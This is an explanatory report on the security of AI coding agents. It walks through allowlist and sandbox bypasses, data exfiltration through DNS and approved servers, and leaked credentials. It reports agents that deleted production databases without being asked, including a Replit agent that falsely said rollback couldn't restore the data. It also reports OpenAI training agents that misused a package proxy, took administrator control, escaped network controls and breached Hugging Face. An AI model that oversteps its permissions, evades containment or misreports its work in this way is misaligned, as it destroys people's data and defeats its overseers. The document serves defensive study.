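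The list failed because Codex checked the command's name and ignored its arguments, the extra words that determine what it does. In Fogel's demonstration, Codex asked for approval before running a download program that was not on the list, but ran the Git command without asking. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0, four weeks after the report.

The first people to assess Fogel's report couldn't reproduce the attack, because the model refused the malicious instruction. Fogel replied that the same prompt may fail nine times and work on the tenth, so the software has to be safe when the model complies. This is a sound way to design a boundary, although it doesn't establish how often a model would comply.

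A command's effect can also change while its name and arguments stay the same. In January 2026, Pillar disclosed a flaw in Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, that worked through environment variables. According to Docker, Cursor let a few commands built into the command line run without approval, even if they weren't on the user's allowlist. An agent that had read malicious text could use them to change variables that other programs read. When the developer then approved an ordinary Git command, Git would run the attacker's code. The approval prompt showed the command correctly, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped.

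According to @IT, the attack worked even when the allowlist was empty. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3 by requiring approval for anything its software can't classify, and its documentation now describes the allowlist as a best-effort measure that people can bypass. Pillar wants the industry to abandon such allowlists and let agents run commands freely, but only inside isolated environments. Docker, which sells such environments, makes a similar case. Isolation would contain the commands, but an isolated agent can still write a file for someone else's program to run.

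Forbidding commands by name has the same weakness. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. The researchers had a language model propose ways around the lists, then tested these in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of workaround. The lists came from public projects, so the figures don't measure how well the vendors' built-in lists would do.

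NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that people who have to answer many approval prompts may get used to approving actions without reading the prompts.

### When the check comes too early

A program may check a file and use it later, and the file can change in between. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

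The Claude Code flaw that Cymulate reported is a simple example. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, the Linux sandbox did not protect a project settings file if it was missing when the session started. Cymulate points out that most projects don't have this file. Code in the sandbox could therefore create it and add a hook, which Claude Code would run with the host's permissions the next time it started. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2.

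Rashidi describes two earlier flaws in which Claude Code acted on a newly opened project before the user had said whether they trusted it. Versions before 1.0.111 could execute the project's code, and in versions before 2.0.65, a malicious project could obtain data, including the user's Anthropic keys.

Standing approvals carry a similar risk. Suppose the developer allows the agent to run the booking program's tests without asking each time. If the agent later edits the test script, the approved command runs code the developer has never seen. NVIDIA advises asking for approval each time an action would cross the sandbox's limits, and considers a single approval for many runs inadequate.

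### Does a human reviewer catch it?

Developers who read an agent's work before using it can still miss changes that affect the host later. An ordinary code review shows a diff, which lists only the lines that changed in the files Git tracks. Projects usually tell Git to ignore installed packages and personal settings, and Git never tracks its own settings folder.

| File | When a program outside may run it | Does it appear in an ordinary diff? |
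|---|---|---|
| Editor tasks | When someone opens the project | Yes, if the project tracks its editor settings |
| Agent hook settings | When a session starts or a turn ends | Shared settings usually do; personal ones often don't |
| Git settings and hooks | At a later Git command | No |
| Language environment | When someone opens the project | Rarely |
| Build script | At the next build or test | Yes |
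| Installed build tool | At the next build, or when someone saves a file | Rarely |
| Continuous-integration definition | When someone submits or merges the change | Yes |

OpenAI acknowledges that the altered Prettier in its example might not appear among Git's changes, and @IT reports the same limitation for hooks. Review can also come too late. Cursor ran the hook that Cohen planted as soon as the agent's turn ended, before anyone could review anything. Developers who open the project in an editor to read the changes may set off a task or a replaced interpreter. In Fogel's attack, the trigger was the command that many developers use to review their changes.

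Review works better when the agent submits a pull request and someone reads it on the code-hosting site before downloading the branch. A pull request doesn't include Git's settings, its hooks or the files that Git ignores. The reviewer can see the remaining risky files, but still has to recognise that a short addition to an editor's settings is a command.

The developer of the booking program doesn't have that protection. The shared folder contains everything the agent wrote there, including files the diff leaves out, and the editor may run some of them before the developer has read any of the repair.

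## How can a task in a test environment reach production data?

If the developer of the booking program stops sharing the folder and tells the agent to work only on staging, the copied code still contains the token for the hosting account. Naming an environment "staging" doesn't by itself stop a request. What the agent can change depends on which address it connects to, what its credential permits there, and which disk holds the data behind that address.

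Replit sells an agent that builds apps, and it also hosts those apps. Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that an app finds its database through a variable with the same name in both environments. The variable holds the address of the development database in the workspace and the address of the production database in the published app. Replit also warns that a different variable can read "production" while the workspace is using the development database.

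Mistaking test data for production data is fairly harmless, but the reverse isn't. In a forum thread titled *Development Database?*, a Replit customer noticed that the heading "Development Database" had appeared above a database of real users' live data. Another user explained that Replit had so far changed only the display and had not yet split the databases. An agent that relied on the heading would have treated customers' records as test data.

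Separate apps can also share storage. Under Replit's older system, copying an app copied its database address too, so work on the copy could change the original's live data.

### How credentials get into a workspace

Few people hand an agent a production key on purpose. The key usually comes along with something else the agent needs.

Developers often put a password in a project file to get something working and leave it there, as the colleague did with the booking program's token. Agents can add more secrets. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* describes research by Apiiro, an application security company, into a settings file that Claude Code keeps in the project folder. When a developer approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the whole command in that file, including any password. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file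 on GitHub, with 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, or about one in fifty of the repositories that had the file. Claude Code sets Git to ignore the file on the developer's machine, but that setting isn't copied with the project. Secret scanners mostly miss these passwords because they look for the distinctive formats of keys, and a password can be an ordinary word. Apiiro counted only public leaks, but the file on a developer's laptop also goes into any workspace that copies or mounts the whole project folder.

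Environment variables are another common source of keys. A program normally inherits them from whatever started it, so when a developer starts an agent from the command line, the agent receives the keys the developer loaded for other work.

Mounting a home folder brings in even more, because command-line tools for hosting, databases and code often save a login there so that the user doesn't have to sign in each time. The Gemini CLI flaw described earlier exposed a Google login token through just one mounted settings folder.

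An agent can also use a login without seeing the credential if someone has already signed in to a tool. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* describes an example that Glow Security calls PixelLeak. Developers had asked agents to show that a visual change worked. The agents' command-line tools couldn't attach screenshots to a private pull request, so the agents created public repositories and put the images there. Glow found more than 13,000 screenshots from over 300 companies. At one manufacturer, the agent used the developer's personal GitHub account and published a utility company's billing records. The manufacturer's security team hadn't noticed because the images weren't in the manufacturer's GitHub account.

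A browser profile can give an agent similar access. It contains cookies, small files that websites use to recognize a logged-in user. An agent using the developer's own profile can open the hosting company's dashboard as the developer, often without a password.

A virtual machine rented from a cloud company can usually request a temporary credential from an identity service at an internal address, so nobody has to store a password on the machine. But the service generally answers any program that can reach it, so an agent on that machine may obtain every permission an administrator gave the machine. Searching the project's files for keys wouldn't reveal this access, a signed-in tool or a browser profile.

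### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation, payment and customer-record software for rental businesses, mostly car rental companies. The main account of its data loss is founder Jer Crane's X post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using Cursor's agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and stored its data on Railway, a hosting service.

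The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, presumably a key or password that one part of the system held and another didn't accept. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. This required a Railway token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

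Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. He says he didn't know it could also delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. The agent sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, which lets programs control the service. Railway's system accepted the token and immediately deleted the production volume, which Crane says took nine seconds.

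Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He adds that the token was account-scoped, the broadest kind Railway offers, which gives access to everything in the account.

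Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power and that nobody could limit one to a single environment. Abdelwahab, however, lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and a login system for outside apps with more detailed permissions. Crane was therefore wrong about environments, but Abdelwahab admits that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave Crane's token more access than the work required. None of the tokens he lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, so a token for the production environment alone could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

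The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, since Crane calls 23 April the day before the incident, and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives 24 April. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* dates Crane's post to Saturday 25 April and describes 30 hours of chaos. Crane had waited that long for an answer about recovery when he wrote the post, but the data was missing for longer. On 27 April, in a post that Tom's Hardware reproduced, he announced that Railway had recovered it.

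Some reports still describe a permanent loss. Techzine wrote that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the past few months of data, which matches Crane's first post but not the later recovery. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery, and his confirmation is fairly credible because he had just criticised Railway in public and had taken legal advice.

What happened to the backups is less clear. Crane believed Railway had deleted them, and quoted a line in its documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that deleting the volume made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery. Either way, Crane couldn't restore recent data himself that weekend.

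Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had been given and said it had broken every one. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises taking some of the details with a grain of salt because the chatbot reported them itself. That seems right, since a language model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what caused its earlier action. The reply is better evidence of which rules were in the agent's instructions, but its claim that all of them were broken is overstated, because the quoted rule about destructive actions refers to Git commands and doesn't literally cover deleting a storage volume.

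The PocketOS incident shows how a credential can let an agent on a staging task reach production. It doesn't test a disposable container, because the agent was working in a code editor on files that included the developer's own. A container would have prevented this deletion if it lacked the token, but not if it held the token and could connect to Railway.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using Replit's AI agent to try "vibe coding", or building a program by describing it to an AI in conversation. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which it could reach without finding a stray access token.

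Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the program. SaaStr says he repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The freeze, which Fortune describes as a protective measure, existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce it.

The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that these numbers come from the agent's own admission. SaaStr repeats them in its account, so they are probably about right. However, the same admission claimed that the agent had destroyed "months of work" in a project that was nine days old. The Stack doubts that "production" was the right word for what it considers a quickly built pet project. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted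 data from the production database, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

Lemkin got the data back. The agent had told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, couldn't restore the database, but he reported in a post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's introductory documentation at the time, a rollback covered database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

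How much else he lost is uncertain. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he lost around 100 hours of work in the incident and that Replit would compensate him. SaaStr, however, says it had spent 100 hours building the app before the deletion.

The underlying cause was that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app. Replit acknowledged this when it announced the change, writing that apps had used a single database "until now", according to the opening reproduced by PulseAugur. SaaStr admits it had never imagined that the preview shared a database with the live app. The agent needed permission to change the database to build the app, and that permission also covered the live records.

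Masad said his team began separating development from production over the following weekend. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change only the development database. It reads production data through a read replica, a copy that accepts no changes. This is a much stronger safeguard than a freeze that works only if the agent obeys it.

Replit separates development databases from production ones, but when a customer publishes an app, any changes the agent made to the development database's structure are also applied to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and asks for approval, but a customer who approves without understanding the warning can still lose a column of live data. The separation also covers only databases that Replit manages. If a customer has stored the address and password of an outside database, protection depends on that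 database's own permissions.

Replit took longer to separate the development and production databases of older apps. On 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss, it shut down the databases that copied apps had shared. Its documentation still includes instructions for checking whether development and production share one database in an older app.

### When reading is enough

A read replica protects records from deletion, but an agent that can only read may still expose them. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which a coding assistant leaked live production passwords and HR tokens during a routine code review. The assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. When it couldn't find its configuration file, it read all the environment variables on the computer instead.

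An agent can send passwords out of its workspace even if it only has permission to read files. Many agents rely on a model that runs on another company's servers, and they send that model the text they read. A review might need only one harmless setting from a configuration file, but an agent that opens the whole file also sends any passwords in it. Deleting the workspace afterwards doesn't remove them from the other company's systems.

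The risk depends on what that company does with the text. Sending a password to a supplier under contract is less dangerous than publishing it on GitHub, but the owner still loses control of some copies and normally has to replace each password to be safe. As with PocketOS, part of the evidence is the assistant's own admission, so the details are somewhat uncertain.

Udinmwen also reports that agents lack institutional memory and ignore earlier warnings. A disposable workspace could make this worse, because a correction given in one session may disappear with the workspace.

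The same concern applies to Replit's read replica. Replit's agent can no longer delete the live customer table but can read names and addresses from it. Whether that is acceptable depends on the data and on where the model runs.

### Which change would have prevented each loss?

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab put more emphasis on the agent, which treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. He conceded that Railway's token process and deletion rules had also contributed.

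The agents at PocketOS and Replit made mistakes, taking destructive actions that nobody had requested. In response to the suggestion that he should have used a better model, Crane said he was already using Anthropic's flagship, with explicit safety rules. More careful behaviour by the agents would have prevented both deletions, but neither customer could guarantee it.

The damage from the agent's mistake also depended on how Railway's API handled deletions. About eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a database volume through the same API. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, while customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard. A faulty script with the same token could also have caused Crane's loss.

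Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. That could have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the person had read the message properly. A confirmation the agent could complete itself would have added very little protection. A practical objection is that companies use APIs for automatic jobs that run with nobody present to confirm them. Abdelwahab says customers' deployment scripts depend on Railway carrying out authenticated requests immediately.

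Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already were. Abdelwahab says Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. A delay suits automatic jobs better than a confirmation step, since the request still succeeds and a person can reverse it later.

His claim that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is too strong. Somebody has to notice a deletion within 48 hours, which isn't certain if it happens on a Friday evening. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't cover commands that erase records inside a database, which is how Replit's agent destroyed data.

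Comparing the cases shows why no single explanation covers all of them:

| Change | PocketOS | Replit | Password exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Not enough, because the token covered both | Would have protected the live records | No effect |
| A token limited to the task | Would have blocked the deletion | Little help while one database served both purposes | Could limit what a stolen token permits |
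| Confirmation by a person | Would probably have stopped it | Would probably have stopped it | No effect on reading, unless it covered file access |
| A 48-hour delay on deleting volumes | Would have made the loss reversible | No effect on commands inside the database | No effect |
| Recent backups the customer can restore | Would have shortened the disruption | Rollback did restore the data | No effect |
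| No live secrets in files or variables the agent can read | Would have removed the token it used | No effect on its normal database access | Would have kept the passwords out |

For PocketOS, the delay is the strongest candidate for the single change that would have prevented the data loss, because it works no matter who makes the mistake or which token they use. The rental businesses would still have been interrupted, but Crane could have reversed the deletion himself on Friday. To prevent the deletion as well, he needed a token with narrower permissions or no token within the agent's reach. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked Railway about improvements, and another customer replied that people should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file. That is good advice, but it depends on every developer remembering every file that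 might contain a key.

Replit needed separate databases, as Masad also concluded. Keeping live secrets out of both the configuration file and the environment variables would have been the most useful way to prevent the password exposure. Moving the passwords from the file to the variables would have failed because the assistant read both.

Railway also recommends that agents connect through a separate service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, so no token has to be stored on disk. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But the PocketOS agent used a token left over from other work, and connecting through this service wouldn't have removed that token from the developer's machine.

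The booking program has the same weakness. Its container holds a hosting company token that may be able to delete production, and nobody has checked the token's scope. To use the token, the agent would need a connection to the hosting company, and its container reaches the internet only through the package proxy. Checking the scope with the hosting company, and replacing the token with one for staging if necessary, would take less time than rebuilding a weekend's reservations.

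## How can a permitted network service become a way out?

The package proxy might not stop the booking program's agent from using the hosting token, depending on what the agent can get the proxy to do.

A workspace has direct access to a destination if it can open a connection there itself, and transitive access if it can get there only through something else that has a connection. A package proxy is meant to provide limited transitive access by fetching packages from registries that the agent can't contact. The proxy needs its own internet connection to do this, so it stays online even when the workspace is cut off.

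An agent can abuse a permitted service by misdirecting it or by taking it over. Misdirection is often done through server-side request forgery, in which the agent sends the service a request that makes it send another request to a destination the agent chooses. This lets the agent use the service's connections one request at a time. If the agent takes over the service, it can run its own commands there and use every connection and credential the service has.

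Server-side request forgery is a network version of Hardy's confused deputy. A firewall lets the forged request through because it comes from the proxy, which is allowed to access the internet, and nothing in the connection shows that an agent composed it. Such requests can also reach internal company systems that accept connections from the proxy but not from the workspace.

The best-documented case comes from the OpenAI research environment used for the cybersecurity tests described earlier. GitLab (2026), which sells software development tools, argues that other companies have the same problem even if they never run such tests. Many ordinary workspaces also have a package proxy on their allowlist.

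### The two services at OpenAI

OpenAI's research environment created a separate container for each training or evaluation run. OpenAI says it wanted to give the agent a usable computer, with a command line, a browser and package installation, and to control its network boundary separately from the container. Internet access varied with the work. OpenAI intended some runs to have none, while others had limited browsing or could install packages.

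Two services could connect these containers to the outside. OpenAI ran the first, JFrog's package store and proxy Artifactory, on its own systems so that containers wouldn't contact public registries directly. The second, WebCache, let some runs read internet content under central rules. OpenAI says the design balanced security against usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time.

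Agents could write to Artifactory as well as read from it, and many runs shared one credential for it, so agents in separate runs could leave each other messages there.

### From a failed attempt to an administrator account

On 8 May 2026, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution for a long time and eventually tried server-side request forgery against Artifactory, one of the few tools it had, but the attempt failed.

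Unlike the agents in the cybersecurity tests, this one had a task close to ordinary office work, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. But it was only one attempt, which is little evidence of how often an agent would do this.

By 26 May, agents had succeeded, partly by using information from the messages. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some cases of forbidden internet access. The first changes to Artifactory that OpenAI describes came in July.

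OpenAI's timeline gives two dates, 26 May and 4 June, for when agents first used Artifactory to reach arbitrary outside hosts. The May requests may have worked only for some addresses. Either way, agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory a month before they took control of it.

Other agents got around the limits of WebCache on 26 May. Their run was allowed to read the web through WebCache, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, datasets and small programs written by its users. The agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, used one to set up a simple web proxy there, and sent a Google search through the proxy. They then used that proxy to set up a second.

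OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode contributed to the July intrusion, but the episode illustrates a limit of allowlists that exists even without software flaws. If a permitted website runs programs for its users, an agent allowed to use the site can also gain access to anything those programs can reach.

On 12 June, the agents got Artifactory to query its own internal management interface, which responded. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens and used it to exchange a forged administrator token for a valid one. Three days later, they were running their own commands inside the service, which gave them control of it, so they no longer needed a way to make it send each request for them.

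OpenAI had a chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to the evaluation and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised no need to stop the run.

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and add-ons that could run commands, and realised that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

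### Out again after the rebuild

OpenAI had a rebuilt Artifactory running early on 6 July. The company removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the parts of the service with the known flaw and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Agents tried three times to reach outside addresses that day and failed each time.

Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again, starting with an open-source project's bug tracker. The rebuilt service had been online for less than 47 hours.

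On the night of 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct connection from the agent that had gained root access to its virtual machine. The agent then got online by exploiting other flaws in Artifactory, the service it had permission to use.

Agents also used public services beyond Artifactory as relays. One service took screenshots of websites. The agents had it open a page that collected information from other sites, then read the results from the screenshot. Another, an application that a customer ran on the cloud computing platform Modal, accepted requests without a login. Agents gained root access inside the customer's container and sent traffic through it. Modal says the agents did not breach its own platform or isolation.

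Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used these connections and credentials exposed on the internet to break into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

OpenAI detected none of this from the outgoing traffic. On 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's identity and access permissions, but these came from separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the activity with the break-in at Hugging Face after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

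### What each control stopped

| Control | What it stopped | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound network controls | Direct connections, even from an agent with root in the virtual machine | Requests that Artifactory made for an agent |
| Artifactory in place of public registries | The need for containers to contact the registries | Misuse of Artifactory's own internet access |
| WebCache for selected runs only | Browsing through WebCache by the other runs | Relays that agents built on a permitted website |
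| The alert of 27 June | Nothing, because staff let the run continue | The seriousness of what responders had found |
| The rebuild of 5–6 July | The known way to become an administrator | Other flaws in Artifactory |
| The alert of 19 July | The evaluations still running that day | More than eleven days of renewed internet access |

The outbound controls worked as designed on 9 July. They governed which connections a container could open, but OpenAI wanted to control where an agent's requests could end up. The controls could do that only if every service the container could reach was either unable to connect onward or reliably refused to do so for an agent. Lampson's transitivity rule applies here too, this time to software that OpenAI used because it expected the software to make the environment safer.

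The rebuild had some lasting effect. On 9 July, agents obtained Artifactory tokens without logging in, but they failed to turn these into administrator access. They regained that access only on 13 July, through yet another flaw. However, they didn't need it to get online, so the rebuild closed the more serious hole but left open the one that let them reach the internet.

Stopping the run on 27 June would have ended that group's activity, at least for a time, but it wouldn't have fixed Artifactory, which agents in other runs had been misusing since May. The better opportunity to intervene was probably the discovery of forbidden internet access around 26 May, before any agent had become an administrator. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, and Axios used that admission for its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*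 (2026).

### How well the accounts agree

JFrog agrees that OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the internet. But JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says OpenAI was running a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. If that event was the discovery on 5 July, "fully patched" can only mean that OpenAI had dealt with the flaws known at the time, because OpenAI says agents got out through a separate flaw on 8 July and took over the service again on 13 July.

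Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. JFrog says the speed of repairs is the leading factor in security. Quick repairs help other customers, but they couldn't protect OpenAI from flaws that only its agents had found.

JFrog also says that OpenAI's security team reported the vulnerabilities immediately. OpenAI did report the token flaw the day after responders found the compromise. But JFrog's description fits the wider misuse of Artifactory less well, since agents had been getting online through the service for almost six weeks by then.

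Hugging Face's evidence supports OpenAI's account of the route the agents took out. OpenAI's Artifactory address appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, which suggests that traffic left through that service. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* quotes Hugging Face as saying the agents used an external code-testing environment as their base for the whole campaign. This matches OpenAI's description of the application on Modal.

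The two companies' accounts give slightly different dates. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, placed the detection earlier that week and attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. Hugging Face's later timeline, as summarised by Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, covers roughly 9 to 13 July. OpenAI's account of the renewed internet access starts on 8 July. These dates are compatible because Hugging Face was reconstructing an attack on its own systems, while OpenAI also had records from inside its research environment.

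The sources also disagree on a smaller point, the date OpenAI first got in touch. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists the contact under 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's later report gives 17 July. In both accounts, OpenAI was asking as a possible victim and didn't yet know its own agents were responsible.

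The events inside OpenAI between May and July are harder to verify. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, carried out an independent review, which OpenAI says was about the models' behaviour. The review therefore gives less assurance about each step through the network than about why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI's account is more credible on the several facts that embarrass the company, such as the decision of 27 June.

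Individual agents may have moved quickly in July, but others had already been probing the one service on the allowlist for two months. GitLab's account of an agent escaping through that service "in an hour" dates from August, before OpenAI published its full report. JFrog puts the computing behind the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by the chips that run AI models). A single agent repairing a program would have far less computing power, but it also wouldn't need to discover a flaw that somebody had already published.

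### When the filter checks the wrong thing

The agents at OpenAI exploited flaws in a service the company ran itself. In October 2026, the security startup AIR described a way out of Vercel Sandbox that passed data through a server on the operator's allowlist.

Vercel, a cloud hosting company, runs each sandbox in a micro-VM and lets customers limit its network traffic. The filter runs on the host, so code in the sandbox can't switch it off. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains how the filter applies rules based on website names. When a program starts an encrypted connection, it sends the name of the server it is trying to reach, and the filter checks that name against the customer's list before connecting.

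When Vercel introduced this filtering, it said that "unauthorized destinations are rejected before any data is transmitted" and that compromised code under such rules "cannot exfiltrate data". Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation, updated in September, calls the filter a critical tool for preventing exfiltration.

Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that AIR researchers found data could still leave the sandbox through an approved server. They designed a digital certificate, a file that computers use to establish identity, and sent it to that server. The certificate could make the server send a request to another server that the attacker controlled, and the request could carry information from the sandbox.

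The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server, so the filter had no forbidden connection to block. The filter checked the name of the server the sandbox connected to, but it couldn't determine where the data would go next. Nic Adams, who runs the security company 0rcus, told Smalley that defenders have to consider what happens after the first connection.

AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch. According to him, Vercel said it needed time because it wasn't clear how to fix it. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so this account comes only from the researchers. The difficulty is plausible because the servers that forward the data may belong to other companies. OpenAI could take Artifactory offline, but Vercel can't change how every server on its customers' allowlists checks certificates.

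AIR has found no evidence that anyone used the flaw in an attack, but Hoffman said that the flaw appeared to be longstanding and that he couldn't rule out an attack. The demonstration weakens Vercel's broad claim that code behind the filter can't send data out, though it doesn't establish how many approved servers would forward data this way. Over the summer, Vercel had offered outside researchers rewards for defeating its sandbox, including its network filter. That programme closed on 1 September, and AIR published its finding on 12 October.

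Filters can also miss traffic that people don't think of as a connection. Before a program contacts a website, it usually looks up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). The query may pass through several servers before it reaches the one responsible for that name. An attacker who runs that last server can receive data that an agent hides in the names it looks up, and can send back instructions in the answers.

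BeyondTrust, a security company, found this opening in a tool that Amazon provides for agents to run code. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that the tool's "sandbox" mode allowed name lookups even when it was configured for no network access. The researchers used these lookups to control a sandbox from outside and extract data it had permission to read. Amazon received the report in September 2025 and decided the behaviour was intended. It recommended a stricter mode for complete isolation and a separate filter for name lookups.

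Docker's sandboxes had a similar gap. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, the allowlist covered web traffic but not name lookups, and Docker's software passed every lookup on to the host. The entry classifies this as a medium-severity vulnerability. That seems better than Amazon's classification because, although lookups may be useful, a customer who chooses a mode with no network access would reasonably expect it to block them.

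Even a correct list of approved destinations helps only if the software enforces it. Docker keeps API keys outside the sandbox, and a proxy on the host attaches them to approved requests. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that in some versions, a change to a third-party add-on could cause the proxy to send a key to an unapproved destination without asking the developer again, even though the key stayed outside the sandbox. The researcher who found the flaw demonstrated it with a test key, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0.

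### Should the workspace have any connection at all?

Complete disconnection would remove these network routes because the agent couldn't reach a package proxy to misdirect it or send data to an approved server that could forward it. Amazon's advice to use the stricter mode follows this reasoning, and Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told The Hacker News that customers should move critical data to that mode immediately. OpenAI did something similar in its emergency response, first denying all outgoing traffic from the affected environment and then removing Artifactory from it.

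OpenAI defends its earlier design by saying that some work needs browsing or packages. This is true of much ordinary programming, and Lampson called total isolation impractical for much the same reason. Disconnecting an agent can also make its task impossible. The 8 May agent began probing Artifactory because it couldn't get the files its task required, so an operator who cuts off access should also check that the agent can still finish the work.

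But an agent that needs packages doesn't always need a live connection while it works. OpenAI's Codex service installs dependencies with internet access, then by default switches the internet off before the agent starts. The developer of the booking program could do the same. If the repair needed another package, the developer could add it and start a new run. This would take some time, but the agent would have no network connection through which to use the hosting token.

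Browsing is harder to prepare for, because an agent often doesn't know which pages it needs until it has read others. An operator can supply saved copies for a fixed test, but not for open-ended research. The case for disconnection is therefore strongest for evaluations like OpenAI's, where the agents were trying to exploit software without the usual safeguards and the organisers could prepare most of the material beforehand.

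OpenAI has since moved closer to this position. Its new rules bar high-risk runs from reaching the internet, either directly or through other systems, except through a service that supplies cached internet content for specific kinds of work. The rules' effectiveness will depend on that service, because agents that can send it requests may try to misdirect it as they did Artifactory.

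## How can one run or user reach another's data?

The container loads components during setup from a cache it shares with the vendor's other customers, even if the developer of the booking program switches off the network before the agent starts. If another customer's agent could replace a component in that cache, the developer's container would load the replacement without anyone having attacked the container itself.

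Runs in separate containers can affect each other through any service they both use. Leakage means one run or user reads another's data. Contamination means one run changes what another receives, and persistence means a run leaves something behind for a later run to find. These can overlap. For example, a password that an agent saves in a shared folder persists there, and leaks when another user's agent reads it.

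Operators usually share services to save time, money or administrative work:

| What the runs share | Why operators share it | How one run could affect another |
|---|---|---|
| Cache or saved setup | Avoids downloading and building the same components again | A later run loads an altered component |
| Package store | Supplies every run with approved software | A run that can write there leaves files or replaces packages |
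| Message queue, which holds jobs until a program collects them | Passes work between programs | A run collects or alters another run's job |
| Agent memory | Lets the agent reuse what it has learned | The agent applies one user's facts to another user's work |
| Tool server, which gives agents access to an outside service | One server can handle many customers | The server returns one customer's data to another |
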